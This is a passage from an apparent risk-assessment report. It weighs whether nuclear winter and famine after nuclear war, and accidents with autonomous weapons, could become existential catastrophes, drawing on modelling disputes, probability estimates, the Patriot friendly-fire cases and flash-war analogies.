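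Alan Robock and colleagues objected that Los Alamos had modelled the wrong kind of fire. The simulated area had as little fuel as a suburb, the wind was too strong, and the simulation covered only 40 minutes. It also used dry air, which leaves out the heat from condensing water vapour that helps carry soot upwards. No firestorm formed in the simulation. In a firestorm, many fires merge, draw in air from all sides and drive smoke much higher than separate fires could.

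In *Reply to Comment by Robock et al.* (2019), the Los Alamos team answered that its modelled wind of 2.4 metres a second was weak enough for a firestorm to form, and that a short simulation covers the period when fires emit most of the soot that can rise high. A run with much more fuel produced 23.8 million tonnes of soot, of which only 1.5 million reached the stratosphere. The team conceded that no firestorm had formed and that condensation needs more research. But it argued that firestorms are unlikely in the dense centres of Indian and Pakistani cities, where most buildings are concrete.

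A third group, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, got a result between those of the other two. In *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange*, Wagman and colleagues (2020) found that the soot would affect the climate for about four years, compared with 8 to 15 in earlier work, and that the amount of fuel in the cities was a key unknown.

The Los Alamos results are a good reason to doubt that 100 small bombs would cause a nuclear winter. They are weaker evidence about a full exchange, because a 100-kiloton warhead sets fire to a much larger area and American and Russian targets include oil refineries and wooden suburbs. Smoke from forest fires in Canada in 2017 and Australia in 2019–20 rose high into the stratosphere and lasted for months, so sunlight can lift soot as the models predict. But those fires sent up at most 20,000 tonnes of soot, 250 times less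 than the five million in dispute, so they don't settle whether a nuclear war would cause a nuclear winter.

Congress asked for an independent review, but the resulting report, the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), did not settle the dispute. The committee ran no models of its own and did not cover fallout. It concluded that scientists can simulate the climate relatively well but understand fires, ecosystems and human behaviour much less well. Nobody has good data on how much burnable material modern cities contain. A blast wave can put out flames or leave rubble that smoulders and flares up later, and it is unclear how rubble burns, how much firefighters could do or how much soot rain would wash out. These uncertainties build up from one step to the next, so the National Academies say nobody can yet put precise numbers on the outcome of any given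 war. They recommend systematic comparisons between models. Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, describes scientists as still divided.

The review also suggests that some well-known scenarios are too large. It estimates that states would use about half their warheads and hold the rest in reserve. Its biggest scenario has 2,000 detonations on a mix of targets, while the best-known famine study models 4,400 detonations on cities.

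### Cooling and famine

If 150 million tonnes of soot did reach the upper atmosphere, the cooling would be extreme. Coupe, Bardeen and colleagues (2019) simulated this with two climate models in *Nuclear winter responses to nuclear war between the United States and Russia*, and in both the world cooled by more than 8°C on average. By comparison, the last ice age was about 5°C colder than today.

Smaller amounts of soot may do much less harm. *Unexpected land-surface warming following a low-to-moderate forcing hypothetical nuclear war* (Cheung, Kushner and colleagues, 2025) simulated 12 to 24 million tonnes in a Canadian climate model that nobody had used for this purpose before. More than two-thirds of the soot was gone within a year, compared with less than a third in earlier studies. With 12 million tonnes, the first summer was warmer than normal, and the world was 0.17°C cooler on average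 in years 6 to 15. Doubling the soot more than tripled that later cooling, to 0.62°C. The model represents the stratosphere coarsely and became unstable above about 40 million tonnes, so it can't simulate the worst cases. Even so, the study adds to the reasons for doubting that a moderate nuclear war would freeze the world's farmland.

Lili Xia and colleagues (2022) produced the most detailed estimates of famine. They ran crop and fishery models on the output of a climate model, then calculated how many people each country could feed in the second year after the war. The table gives five of their cases.

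| War | Warheads on cities | Soot, million tonnes | Direct deaths | People without food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India–Pakistan | 100 of 15 kilotons | 5 | 27 million | 255 million |
| India–Pakistan | 250 of 15 kilotons | 16 | 52 million | 926 million |
| India–Pakistan | 250 of 100 kilotons | 37 | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
| India–Pakistan | 500 of 100 kilotons | 47 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
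| United States and allies, Russia, China | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 150 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

Calories from the main crops fell by 7% in the smallest war, by up to 50% in a war producing 47 million tonnes of soot, and by about 90% in the largest. Fish could not replace the lost calories, because wild sea fish supply only about 0.5% of the total calories from crops and fisheries.

The death tolls depend on what people do as well as on the weather. Xia and colleagues assumed that international food trade stops, that people eat all stored food in the first year, and that half of the grain now fed to animals goes to people. If people shared food equally across countries, wasted none and ate all the animal feed, everyone could survive the war with 47 million tonnes of soot. Most of the 2.5 billion deaths projected for that war would come from failing to share food, which governments could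 do something about. In the largest war, even perfect sharing would provide only about 1,080 calories a day, when people need about 1,910 to stay active and keep their weight. Everyone would slowly starve on that amount, so some people could survive only if they got more than an equal share.

The study also leaves out farmers switching to hardier crops and emergency foods that need little or no sunlight, such as sugar from wood or protein from bacteria fed on methane. *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system* reports work on such foods by the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, a charity, and recommends pilot field trials under simulated nuclear winter conditions. Xia and colleagues think the switch would be hard to make by the second year. Other omissions make their results too optimistic, because the models assume that farmers still have fuel, fertiliser and working roads,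 and leave out killing frosts and ultraviolet damage to crops.

### From famine to permanent ruin

Even the largest of these wars would be a global catastrophe rather than an existential one if the survivors rebuilt. Of the 6.7 billion people in the study, 5.3 billion would die, leaving about 1.4 billion. If 99% of those then died in the chaos that followed, 14 million people would remain, more than the few million thought to have been alive when farming began.

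Some survivors would probably live in countries that could still grow food. In the simulations, cooler weather suits Australian wheat, and Australia's output of major crops and sea fish in the second year is 24% higher than normal, even with 150 million tonnes of soot. New Zealand also suffers less than most countries. Both countries might have to cope with large numbers of refugees and do without imported fuel, medicines and machine parts.

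The researcher Luisa Rodriguez argues that a collapse of civilisation would rarely lead to extinction. Extinction would require an extreme loss of life, and the damage would be uneven, so some regions would fare far better than others. Survivors could live for a time on stores of food, fuel and tools while learning to produce their own, and these stores would last longer with fewer people to share them. People have also lived through terrible disasters before, such as the Black Death, which killed between a third and half of all Europeans without ending European civilisation.

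Her strongest argument is about the number of separate groups. Suppose 100 groups survive in different places and each has a 90% chance of dying out. If their fates are independent, the chance that all die out is 0.9^100, or about 1 in 38,000. But if there is a 1% chance of something that would kill every group, such as an engineered pathogen released during the war, the chance of extinction is at least 1%. The risk of extinction therefore depends mostly on threats that could reach everyone.

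A nuclear winter is one such threat, because it would cool the whole world for about a decade. Past disasters were also easier to recover from in some ways. The Black Death left buildings, tools and fields intact, and most survivors already knew how to farm. Toon compares nuclear winter to the aftermath of the asteroid impact 66 million years ago, which wiped out about 75% of known species. But the lecture notice describes that disaster as physically similar but more extreme, and many small mammals survived it without the human ability to store grain, build shelters or sail to a warmer coast.

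The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War* warns that even a limited nuclear exchange could cause failures far from the fighting, because food, water, power, trade and finance depend on one another and have little slack. This interdependence makes a widespread collapse more likely, but it is much weaker evidence about whether people would later recover.

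Survivors would have several advantages over the first farmers: high-yielding crops, domestic animals, books, and refined metal in the ruins of cities. Farming also began independently in several parts of the world, which suggests that people would readily return to it. We can be less confident that they would rebuild industry, because the industrial revolution happened only once before spreading. The most accessible coal and oil are already gone, so a second industrial revolution might have to rely more on charcoal and water power.

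Survivors would also have many centuries to rebuild. If they had only a 5% chance of rebuilding industry in any given century, the chance of failing in all 100 of the next 100 centuries would be 0.6%. For the loss to be permanent, something would have to keep the chance of rebuilding near zero, or another disaster would have to strike before they recovered. Unrecoverable collapse is therefore unlikely, but the risk is not negligible because nobody has observed a global civilisation trying to recover.

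A war could also do lasting harm without preventing recovery. The philosopher William MacAskill has suggested that the most important effect of a nuclear war in the very long run might be on the values of the civilisation that follows. If a permanent dictatorship took over afterwards, this report would count it under seizures of power.

### Two estimates, 18,000 times apart

Vasco Grilo, who has worked as a contractor for the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, calculated the yearly chance that nuclear war causes human extinction:

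1.31% × 4.22% × 1 in 1,000,000 ≈ 5.5 in ten billion

This estimate combines three numbers: the yearly chance that someone detonates a nuclear weapon as an act of war, the chance that the world then produces too little food for everyone, and the chance that the shortage leads to extinction. Toby Ord estimates the chance of existential catastrophe from nuclear war at 1 in 1,000 per century, or about 1 in 100,000 a year, which is 18,000 times higher than the estimate from these three numbers.

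The first number accounts for almost none of this gap, because 1.31% is close to the usual baseline. The second comes from a million simulated wars, which varied in the number of warheads, the share aimed at cities and the soot per kiloton. For soot per kiloton, Grilo combined two estimates, based on the work of the rival research groups, that differ by a factor of 68. Food ran short only above 84 million tonnes of soot, on the optimistic assumption that adaptation would help about as much as sharing food equally, wasting none and eating all the animal feed. But raising the first number to 2.4% and the second to 100% would multiply the result by only 43, leaving a gap of more than 400-fold.

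Most of the disagreement is therefore about the last number. The table keeps Grilo's first two numbers and changes only that one.

| Chance of the final outcome, given too little food | Yearly risk | Ord's figure is higher by |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 (Grilo, extinction) | 5.5 in ten billion | 18,000 times |
| 1 in 100,000 | 5.5 in a billion | 1,800 times |
| 1 in 10,000 | 5.5 in 100 million | 180 times |
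| 1.8% | 1 in 100,000 | no gap |

Grilo's estimate of one in a million has a weak basis. A typical mammal species lasts about a million years, so one in a million is roughly its chance of dying out in an ordinary year, not in a year of worldwide famine after a nuclear war. The climate scientist Luke Oman, who co-wrote one of the main nuclear winter papers, guessed that 150 million tonnes of soot would have a chance of between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 of causing human extinction. These two probabilities are the middle rows of the table.

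The rest of the gap could come from the outcomes the two estimates cover. Ord's figure includes any permanent loss of humanity's potential, while Grilo's covers only extinction. Someone could think extinction almost impossible and still agree with Ord if they gave a global food shortage a 1.8% chance of leading to unrecoverable collapse. Grilo replies that full recovery would be extremely likely, so the risk of extinction is a good guide to the long-term importance of nuclear war. This is a reasonable guess, but the chance of recovery would have to be more than 98% to rule out Ord's figure.

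Grilo's headline estimate is lower still, at about 6 in a trillion a year. It is the geometric mean of the result above and a far smaller number extrapolated from deaths in past wars, nearly all of which involved no nuclear weapons. If the two numbers were equally likely to be right, the correct estimate would be their ordinary average, about 2.8 in ten billion a year. The chance that the whole calculation is mistaken matters even more. A 1 in 1,000 chance that Ord's figure was right instead would alone contribute 1 in 100 million a year, 18 times as much as Grilo's chain.

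Forecasters' estimates are much closer to Ord's. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, which counted fewer than 5,000 survivors as extinction, the median superforecaster gave a 0.074% chance that nuclear war would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median nuclear specialist gave 0.55%. Dividing these by the same groups' forecasts for a nuclear war that kills a tenth of humanity gives a chance of roughly 2% and 7%, respectively, that such a war would cause extinction. These chances look too high given the forecasters' own explanations, in which many wrote that extinction was nearly impossible because people would survive on islands, in the Southern Hemisphere or in remote tribes. The mismatch is probably because few people can tell a chance of 1 in 1,000 from one of 1 in 1,000,000.

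A better estimate for a full exchange with today's arsenals is a product of three judgments:

chance of a severe nuclear winter × chance that civilisation then collapses worldwide × chance that it never recovers

Multiplying the middle values of 20%, 20% and 5% gives 0.2%, or 1 in 500. The low values of 5%, 5% and 1% give 1 in 40,000, and the high values of 50%, 50% and 20% give 5%. Extinction probably accounts for a tenth or less of the middle figure, and unrecoverable collapse accounts for the rest. The formula leaves out collapse without a severe winter, which should be easier to recover from because most of the world's farmland would still be usable.

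If the chance of a full exchange by 2100 is 7%, the middle estimate of existential risk is 0.014%, or about 1 in 7,000, and the low and high estimates are about 1 in 570,000 and 1 in 290. At the baseline rate of 0.1% a year for a full exchange, Ord's figure implies that 1% of such wars would be existential. That is five times the middle estimate of 0.2%, but well within the range.

### A much larger arsenal

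These estimates assume that arsenals stay roughly as large as they are now. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by Forethought, a group that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues that they could become far larger. If AI and robots could do nearly all the work in mines and factories, they could build more robots and factories without waiting for human workers. Industrial output might then double every few years or even months, and states could use it to multiply their arsenals by orders of magnitude. As a partial precedent, the destructive power of the world's explosives grew ten-thousandfold between 1925 and its peak in the 1980s. Forethought thinks a catastrophic nuclear winter is unlikely with today's arsenals but much more likely with arsenals orders of magnitude larger.

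Such a build-up could matter more than any change in the yearly chance of war, because the chance that a full exchange would be existential can multiply far more than the chance that one happens. A 7% chance of a full exchange can rise at most 14-fold before war is certain, and even the pessimistic AI scenario raised the rate of large wars less than fourfold. The 0.2% chance that such a war is existential could in principle rise 500-fold. If larger arsenals raised it to 10%, existential risk by 2100 would go from 0.014% to 0.7%, even if war became no more likely.

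Soot would not increase in proportion to the number of warheads. In the famine study, 500 warheads of 100 kilotons on India and Pakistan produce 47 million tonnes of soot, while nearly nine times as many warheads on other countries produce only about three times as much soot. The targets differ, but additional warheads on a city that has already burned would also add little soot. The National Academies add that once smoke is thick enough, more of it may block little additional sunlight.

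The greater danger is that countries that would escape attack today could become targets. A state at war now has little reason to use scarce warheads on New Zealand. With a million warheads, it could spare some for neutral countries, and might attack them to stop them from dominating the world afterwards. The world's urban land covers about 29 times the area that Suh estimated for a Russian first strike, and all land outside Antarctica covers about 2,000 times that area. Fallout would also keep increasing with the number of warheads used, even after the cities had no fuel left to burn. Larger arsenals would therefore undermine Rodriguez's best argument, because groups of survivors in distant places could all die in the same war.

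Several things could limit a build-up:

- States may not want one. The world had about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s and has about 12,000 now, although the world economy has more than doubled since then. A few hundred warheads that can survive an attack are enough to deter most enemies.
- Uranium could run short. A simple bomb takes about 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, which requires about five tonnes of natural uranium. Mines produce roughly 60,000 tonnes a year, enough for about 12,000 bombs if power stations got none. A hundredfold arsenal would need about six million tonnes, most of what geologists have identified as recoverable. Reactors that turn ordinary uranium into plutonium could stretch this supply a long way.
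- Growth takes time. A thousandfold increase requires ten doublings, or a decade at one doubling a year, and Forethought expects the early stages to be slower because people would still have to help build the first robots.
- Rivals would notice. Enrichment plants, reactors and missile fields are hard to hide, so other states would have time to negotiate, threaten or start building too.

The first limit is the strongest today, but good missile defences could weaken it. To get 100 warheads through a defence that stops 99%, a state must launch 10,000. But the same industrial growth could also pay for years of stored food, indoor farms and deep shelters, which would make each war less likely to be existential.

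A build-up of this kind therefore seems unlikely, but it could still account for most of the existential risk from nuclear war. Suppose there is a 5% chance that arsenals grow a hundredfold, and that this would happen early enough for nearly all of the 7% chance of a full exchange to come afterwards. If 10% of full exchanges with these larger arsenals would be existential, this scenario alone would add 0.035 percentage points to existential risk by 2100, two and a half times the middle estimate for today's arsenals.

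## Judge whether an autonomous weapons accident could be existential

An accident with autonomous weapons could start a nuclear war between states that never meant to fight one. Some people also fear that malfunctioning weapons could do the killing directly, or that a country could permanently lose control of an automated army. *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), defines an accident as a failure that causes unintended harm to people. Since these weapons exist to cause harm, the harm is unintended when they hurt people nobody meant to hurt, or attack at a time or place nobody chose.

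The claim that such an accident could be existential has four premises:

1. An autonomous weapon fails and attacks the wrong targets.
2. The same failure happens in many weapons at about the same time.
3. People can't stop the weapons before they do great harm.
4. The harm grows to a scale from which humanity never recovers.

Premises 1 to 3 describe the event, and premise 4 is about how likely the event would be to cause an existential catastrophe if it happened. Each premise has weaker evidence than the one before it.

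### What armies already use

A few autonomous weapons have existed for years, such as the Israeli Harpy, a munition that hunts radars. But Scharre (2016) wrote in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* that autonomous weapons "generally do not exist" and that no country had said it intended to build fully autonomous ones. Aguirre (2020) later pointed, in *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care about autonomous weapons*, to attack drones with growing autonomy in the wars in Libya and Nagorno-Karabakh.

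The weapons have since spread. *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), by the International Committee of the Red Cross, calls them "already a reality". *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), by the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, says that armies are deploying them in Ukraine. Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026) reports that the Pentagon set up an Autonomous Warfare Command in October 2026. It also cites campaigners who say that armies have tested or used such weapons in Gaza.

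There is little public evidence on how many of these weapons are in service or how often they attack without a person's approval. A drone that can choose its own target may still have a pilot on most flights, and an outsider usually can't tell which flights had one. Nobody can therefore calculate an accident rate for autonomous weapons, and the evidence for the first three premises comes mostly from air defences, aircraft, power stations and financial markets.

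### Failures will happen

The sociologist Charles Perrow used the term "normal accidents" for disasters in systems with two features. Their parts interact in more ways than anyone can map, and the parts are tightly coupled, so one failure sets off the next with no slack in between. Such accidents may be rare, but they are close to inevitable over enough time. UNIDIR expects at least some autonomous weapons to have both features.

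Software errors alone make some failures likely. Scharre reports that rigorous testing can reduce coding errors to between 0.1 and 0.5 per 1,000 lines. The F-35 fighter has more than 20 million lines of code, so even at that standard it would contain 2,000 to 10,000 errors. Most would never matter, but nobody can test every combination of circumstances to find the ones that would. Image-recognition systems can also make mistakes that look nothing like human ones. In one experiment, a system labelled images resembling static as animals or objects with more than 99.6% confidence.

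The American Patriot air-defence system shows how such failures can kill. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, it shot down two friendly aircraft:

- On 24 March, a Patriot's software mistook a British Tornado for a missile of the kind that homes in on radars. The electronic system for recognising friendly aircraft should have caught the error but failed, as it had in many exercises. The operator then trusted the software and approved the shot, which killed the crew.
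- On 2 April, another battery detected a ballistic missile that did not exist, probably because of interference between radars. The operator switched the battery to "ready" without realising, or remembering, that it was in a mode that would make it fire automatically. The missile hit an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Investigators never established why it homed in on that aircraft.

These shootings were two of the system's 11 engagements in the invasion, or 18%, a rate that Army investigators called unacceptable. But the Army had 60 batteries in the field and coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, so the batteries had millions of chances to make a mistake. If there were two million encounters and each carried a one-in-a-million chance of a wrong shot, the chance of at least one wrong shot would be 86%. A large automated force could therefore have a very good safety record per encounter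 and still have fatal accidents in every war.

### Identical weapons can fail together

Scharre's main worry is that large numbers of weapons could fail at once. Thousands of copies of one program might all make precisely the same mistake, which is extremely unlikely with thousands of soldiers.

Suppose an army has 10,000 drones and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of attacking the wrong target on a given day. If the failures are independent, an average of one drone a day will attack the wrong target, and the army will never see all of them fail together. If every failure comes from one shared flaw, the average is the same, but all 10,000 drones fail together on one day in 10,000. Years of testing could easily miss such a flaw.

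Shared flaws have caused simultaneous failures in real aircraft. When eight American F-22 fighters crossed the international date line on their first deployment to the Pacific, all their onboard computers failed. The software could not handle the change of date, and nobody had tested for it.

The Patriot cases are more reassuring on this point. Other batteries presumably had the same weaknesses, yet each shooting involved only one battery, because the fault appeared only when a particular aircraft or a stray signal triggered it. A mass failure needs a shared trigger as well as a shared flaw. The date line was one, and a bad software update could be another.

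A mass accident also requires the weapons' sensors, steering and warheads to keep working while the choice of targets goes wrong. The F-22s' computers instead shut down, which endangered only the pilots. Random bugs will seldom cause a failure limited to targeting, but an enemy could cause one on purpose by hacking the weapons, sending them false data or tricking them into a predictable reaction. A mass failure is therefore probably more likely in wartime than the peacetime record suggests.

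### How long until someone stops them?

Scharre measures the danger of an autonomous weapon by its damage potential, the harm it could do before a person can correct it. For a force of many weapons, this is roughly

damage potential = weapons active × attacks per hour × hours until correction × harm per attack

Ammunition limits how many attacks the weapons can make. If 1,000 drones each make six attacks an hour and half an hour passes before anyone stops them, the formula gives 3,000 attacks. But if each drone carries only two missiles, they can make at most 2,000.

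Scharre compares four weapons that could all use the same sensor to hunt enemy radars. A HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that a person has chosen, so a faulty one can do little harm elsewhere. A Harpy can search for more than two and a half hours, and its operators may be unable to call it back, but it can destroy only one target. A reusable drone that asks permission before each shot could waste one missile before its controller noticed a fault. A fully autonomous version could fly for 8 to 24 hours and keep attacking until it ran out of ammunition.

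A human supervisor helps only if they understand the problem in time. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, several safety systems and the operators reacted within 13 seconds of the first fault, but the operators took eight minutes to discover that one vital valve was closed, and two hours and 20 minutes to discover that another was stuck open. UNIDIR adds that in aviation, more automation has sometimes increased people's workload and left them struggling to understand what the machine is doing.

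The accident that makes autonomous weapons malfunction could also disable the signal meant to recall them. At Fukushima in 2011, an earthquake cut off grid power and caused the tsunami that disabled 12 of the plant's 13 backup generators. A recall order could likewise fail if it depends on the same radio link or software as the faulty targeting system.

People are much better at stopping accidents over days. After the Patriot shot down the Tornado, the Army kept its batteries on standby to prevent automatic firing. This precaution was imperfect, since a Patriot shot down a second aircraft nine days later, but two aircraft in a whole invasion does not amount to a force out of control. Premise 3 is therefore plausible for minutes or hours but, for present weapons, very unlikely for weeks.

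### From flash crash to flash war

Rival states' automated weapons could also set each other off even if each one works as designed. This might lead to a flash war, in which fighting escalates faster than people can intervene. The name comes from the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones index of American shares fell by about 9%, most of it within minutes.

American regulators later traced the crash to a nervous market and one very large automated sale of futures contracts, which are agreements to trade at a set price on a future date. High-speed trading programs bought the contracts and quickly resold them, often to one another. In 14 seconds, these programs traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. An automatic safeguard at the Chicago exchange then paused trading in the contracts for five seconds. Prices began to recover, and they regained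 most of the loss within half an hour.

A military version could start with two patrols that have orders to answer any attack with slightly more force. Suppose one drone fires a single missile by mistake, and a reply comes every ten seconds, each 20% larger than the attack before it. The thirtieth reply, five minutes later, would be about 237 times as large as the first shot. But if the two patrols carried 100 missiles between them, they would run out during the sixteenth reply, less than three minutes after the mistake.

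Aguirre gives a good reason why careful design may not prevent this. Commanders want their weapons to behave predictably, but an enemy can exploit predictable behaviour, so each side has reason to make its weapons quick and hard to predict. Neither side can test how the two forces will interact, because neither has the other's software. Restraint can also look like a military weakness, because a restrained weapon may lose to an unrestrained one.

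In some ways a flash war would be worse than a flash crash. No authority can pause two hostile armies the way a single exchange could pause trading for everyone. After the crash, the exchanges cancelled thousands of trades made at absurd prices, but the sinking of a ship can't be reversed. Falling prices also attract buyers, which helps a market recover, whereas losses in battle give leaders a reason to hit back.

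Other differences make a flash war less dangerous. Trading programs can place thousands of orders a second for as long as they have money, while weapons have to travel to their targets and soon run out of ammunition. After the first few minutes, people have to decide whether to send more. A brief fight between drones need not cause a war, just as the crash did not cause a recession. The market comparison is therefore good evidence that a clash could start and grow without anyone wanting it, but we can learn very little from it about whether leaders would then continue the fight or turn to nuclear weapons, which they control separately.

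### Direct killing

Malfunctioning weapons could kill everyone only if there were enough of them close enough to everyone. The number of deaths cannot exceed

weapons active at once × attacks each can make × deaths per attack

If 100,000 drones each made four attacks and every attack killed five people, two million people would die. That would be by far the worst weapons accident in history, but it would kill only about one in 4,000 people worldwide.

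Killing eight billion people with small drones that hit their target half the time would take about 16 billion drones. Aguirre suggests that mass production could cut the cost to about $100 each, which would make the total $1.6 trillion. The world's governments spend more than that on their armed forces every year, so cost alone would not rule out such a force. But no army has a reason to build two armed drones for every person alive, which is a greater obstacle than the cost.

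The drones would also have to be in the right places when the fault occurred. A sceptical commenter on Aguirre's post points out that $100 drones can fly only about 100 metres, while the best consumer models can fly up to 8 kilometres but cost hundreds or thousands of dollars. Even with the longer range, an attack covering all inhabited land would need roughly 650,000 release points. The commenter adds that most people are inside buildings or vehicles at any moment, and that the drones would run out of energy within minutes.

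Aguirre replies that this assumes weapons will barely improve. His reply is fair for deliberate drone swarm attacks, because an attacker can choose the best weapon and move it close to the victims, but it is much weaker for accidents. A fault can misdirect only weapons that are already built, armed and within reach of their victims, and armies don't station weapons near every village in neutral countries.

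Even an accident that killed 99% of humanity would leave 80 million people, and unlike the survivors of a nuclear winter, they would still have a normal climate and most of their tools. The chance that an accident with weapons like today's will directly cause an existential catastrophe this century is well under one in a million, which is too small to affect any comparison with the other routes.

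### A force that nobody can recall

An army might lose control of its weapons without an immediate massacre. Scharre compares an uncontrolled weapon to a mad guard dog that no longer responds to commands. It might not attack anyone, but nobody could safely go near it. Scharre credits John Borrie of UNIDIR with the point that many such weapons could amount to "accidental mining" over a wide area.

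Most abandoned autonomous weapons would probably stop working sooner than landmines, which need no fuel and have made farmland unusable for decades after wars. Drones and ground robots need charging, spare parts and ammunition, and in present armies people supply all of these. If half of an abandoned force broke down each week, about one weapon in 1,000 would still work after ten weeks. Solar-powered sentry guns might last for years, but they could not reload themselves or follow people who moved away.

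A country in this position might have its roads and ports blocked by its own weapons while a rival decided whether to invade. If either country had nuclear weapons, the outcome could be far worse than the original fault. Otherwise the loss should be temporary. It could become permanent if someone else took over the weapons, but that would be a coup if a group of people did it, and an AI takeover if an AI system did it in pursuit of its own goals. In both cases, something more than an accident would keep humanity from recovering.

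### An accident between nuclear powers

The most plausible path from an accident to existential catastrophe is a war between nuclear-armed states, which could begin with a drone on patrol. Launching a Harpy is already a decision to attack, because it can't be recovered, but a reusable drone can patrol a tense border in peacetime. Scharre warns that sending out a fully autonomous one could amount to letting a machine decide whether to start a war. The drone could cause an accident even by firing on an otherwise legitimate target, if its commanders only wanted to watch that day.

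Autonomous weapons could also make such encounters more common. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues, 2024) argues that replacing soldiers with machines makes offensive wars politically easier to wage. Leaders may send a drone into airspace where they would not risk a pilot.

Aguirre uses estimates that a war between nuclear powers is 0.5% to 20% likely over the next few decades and would kill one to seven billion people. A 10% relative increase in that probability would add between about 500,000 and 150 million expected deaths. He thinks automation would save tens of thousands of soldiers at most, so even a small increase in the chance of nuclear war would far outweigh that benefit.

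The sceptical commenter disputes both sides of this calculation. Wars involving states were killing about 87,000 people a year, so if automation cut those deaths by a quarter, it would save about 650,000 lives over 30 years. But if a nuclear war would kill four billion people, raising the chance of one by only 0.016 percentage points would, on average, cancel out that saving. Autonomous weapons would therefore have to reduce the chance of nuclear war, or leave it almost unchanged, to save lives on balance. The commenter concedes that the danger of escalation seems much more important than the direct effects.

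Autonomous weapons might reduce the risk of escalation. The same commenter argues that an incident is less likely to escalate if few people die in it, because leaders face less pressure for revenge. There is some support for this. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone, and President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying that killing 150 people would be disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. But an autonomous weapon may hit a crewed ship or a barracks, and then this argument would not apply.

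Leaders can also accept that an incident was an accident. In March 2022 India fired a cruise missile into Pakistan by mistake and took two days to admit it. The missile carried no warhead and killed nobody, and Pakistan protested but did not strike back. One such case from a quiet period doesn't show that the risk is low. In a crisis, a government that receives an apology has to consider that a deliberate attacker would apologize too.

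The commenter also asks how autonomous weapons can be so dangerous if their users see them as safe. A general who replaces pilots with drones immediately sees that the pilots are safer, but the added risk of war is small on any one mission and falls mostly on other people. A sensible general could therefore make choices that are bad for the world as a whole.

The sceptic kbog (2019) goes further in *On AI weapons*, concluding that autonomous weapons may do more good than harm, and that critics worry too much about accidents and too little about who would control the weapons in a domestic power struggle. The point about control is strong, but it concerns coups rather than malfunctions, so it does not show that accidents between nuclear powers are harmless.

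In *Military Artificial Intelligence as Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk* (2022), Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke consider swarms of autonomous weapons unlikely to cause a global catastrophe in the near term, because of limits on production and cost. They see much more potential for catastrophe where military AI affects nuclear weapons. Global catastrophe is a lower threshold than existential catastrophe, so their doubts about swarms apply even more strongly to the latter. Aguirre leans the same way in a reply below his post, saying that, at least in the medium term, weapons that can't replicate themselves would add to catastrophic risk mainly by escalating a conflict to nuclear war.

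Autonomous weapons are therefore at most a contributing cause of existential catastrophe for now, as the sceptics argue, but Aguirre is right that their contribution could still lead to a great many deaths. Accidents involving these weapons are a risk factor for nuclear war, and any resulting catastrophe belongs under the nuclear route.

### How much accidents could add

Suppose accidents raise the yearly chance of nuclear war from 1.0% to 1.2%, and 1 in 100 nuclear wars is existential. The added existential risk is

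0.002 × 0.01 = 0.00002

or 2 in 100,000 a year, which comes to about 0.2% over a century.

An increase of 0.2 percentage points in the annual risk of nuclear war is not absurd. It would follow from one serious accident between nuclear-armed states every five years, if each had a 1% chance of leading to nuclear war. The 1% is a guess, but an average risk of about that size per near miss would be consistent with the 60 known near misses and the absence of nuclear war since 1945. Accidents that happen too fast for people to intervene could be more dangerous than the average near miss.

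The estimate that 1 in 100 nuclear wars would be existential is harder to defend for today's arsenals. If one nuclear war in ten becomes a full exchange, and 0.2% of full exchanges are existential, then only 1 nuclear war in 5,000 is existential. The added risk falls from 2 in 100,000 a year to 4 in 10 million. The 1 in 100 estimate would require about 10% of full exchanges to be existential, which might be true if states built arsenals a hundred times larger. The table shows how much each number affects the result.

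| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious accidents between nuclear-armed states | 1 in 20 years | 1 in 5 years | 1 in 2 years |
| Chance that each leads to nuclear war | 0.2% | 1% | 2% |
| Added chance of nuclear war per year | 0.01% | 0.2% | 1% |
| Added existential risk by 2100, today's arsenals | 1 in 680,000 | 1 in 34,000 | 1 in 6,800 |
| Added existential risk by 2100, much larger arsenals | 1 in 14,000 | 0.15% | 0.7% |

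The 1 in 5,000 could be too low for this kind of war. A clash between American and Chinese drones is more likely to end in a full exchange than an average nuclear war is, since that might involve only India and Pakistan or a single warhead. If half of the wars that began with an accident became full exchanges, every figure in the row for today's arsenals would be five times higher, and the middle one would be about 1 in 6,800.

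The added deaths are much less speculative than the added existential risk. An extra 0.2% chance of nuclear war each year adds up to a 14% chance of at least one additional war by 2100. Anyone who ranks dangers by how many people they kill should therefore take these accidents seriously, even if the existential risk is only 1 in 34,000.

### What would make the direct path matter

Three changes could undermine the argument that malfunctioning weapons soon run out of fuel, ammunition and targets.

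**Production without people.** Suppose a runaway force of 10,000 weapons loses half its weapons each week. If automated factories replace 40% of the force each week, it shrinks by 10% a week and has about 40 weapons left after a year. If they replace 60%, it grows by 10% a week and has about 1.4 million. A fairly small difference in the replacement rate could therefore determine whether an accident dies out or spreads, much as a small difference in transmission can with an infectious disease. Sustained growth would require factories that could build more factories, along with mines, power stations and chip plants that people could not switch off. Nothing like this exists, although the industrial growth Forethought describes, in which robots build more robots, would provide much of it.

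**Much larger numbers.** Aguirre notes that physics allows for weapons the size of gnats. Ten million of these drones, each carrying poison, could fit in a suitcase and fly at about one kilometre an hour. A few large stockpiles could hold several for every person on Earth. At that speed, however, they would take months or years to reach their victims without a way to recharge.

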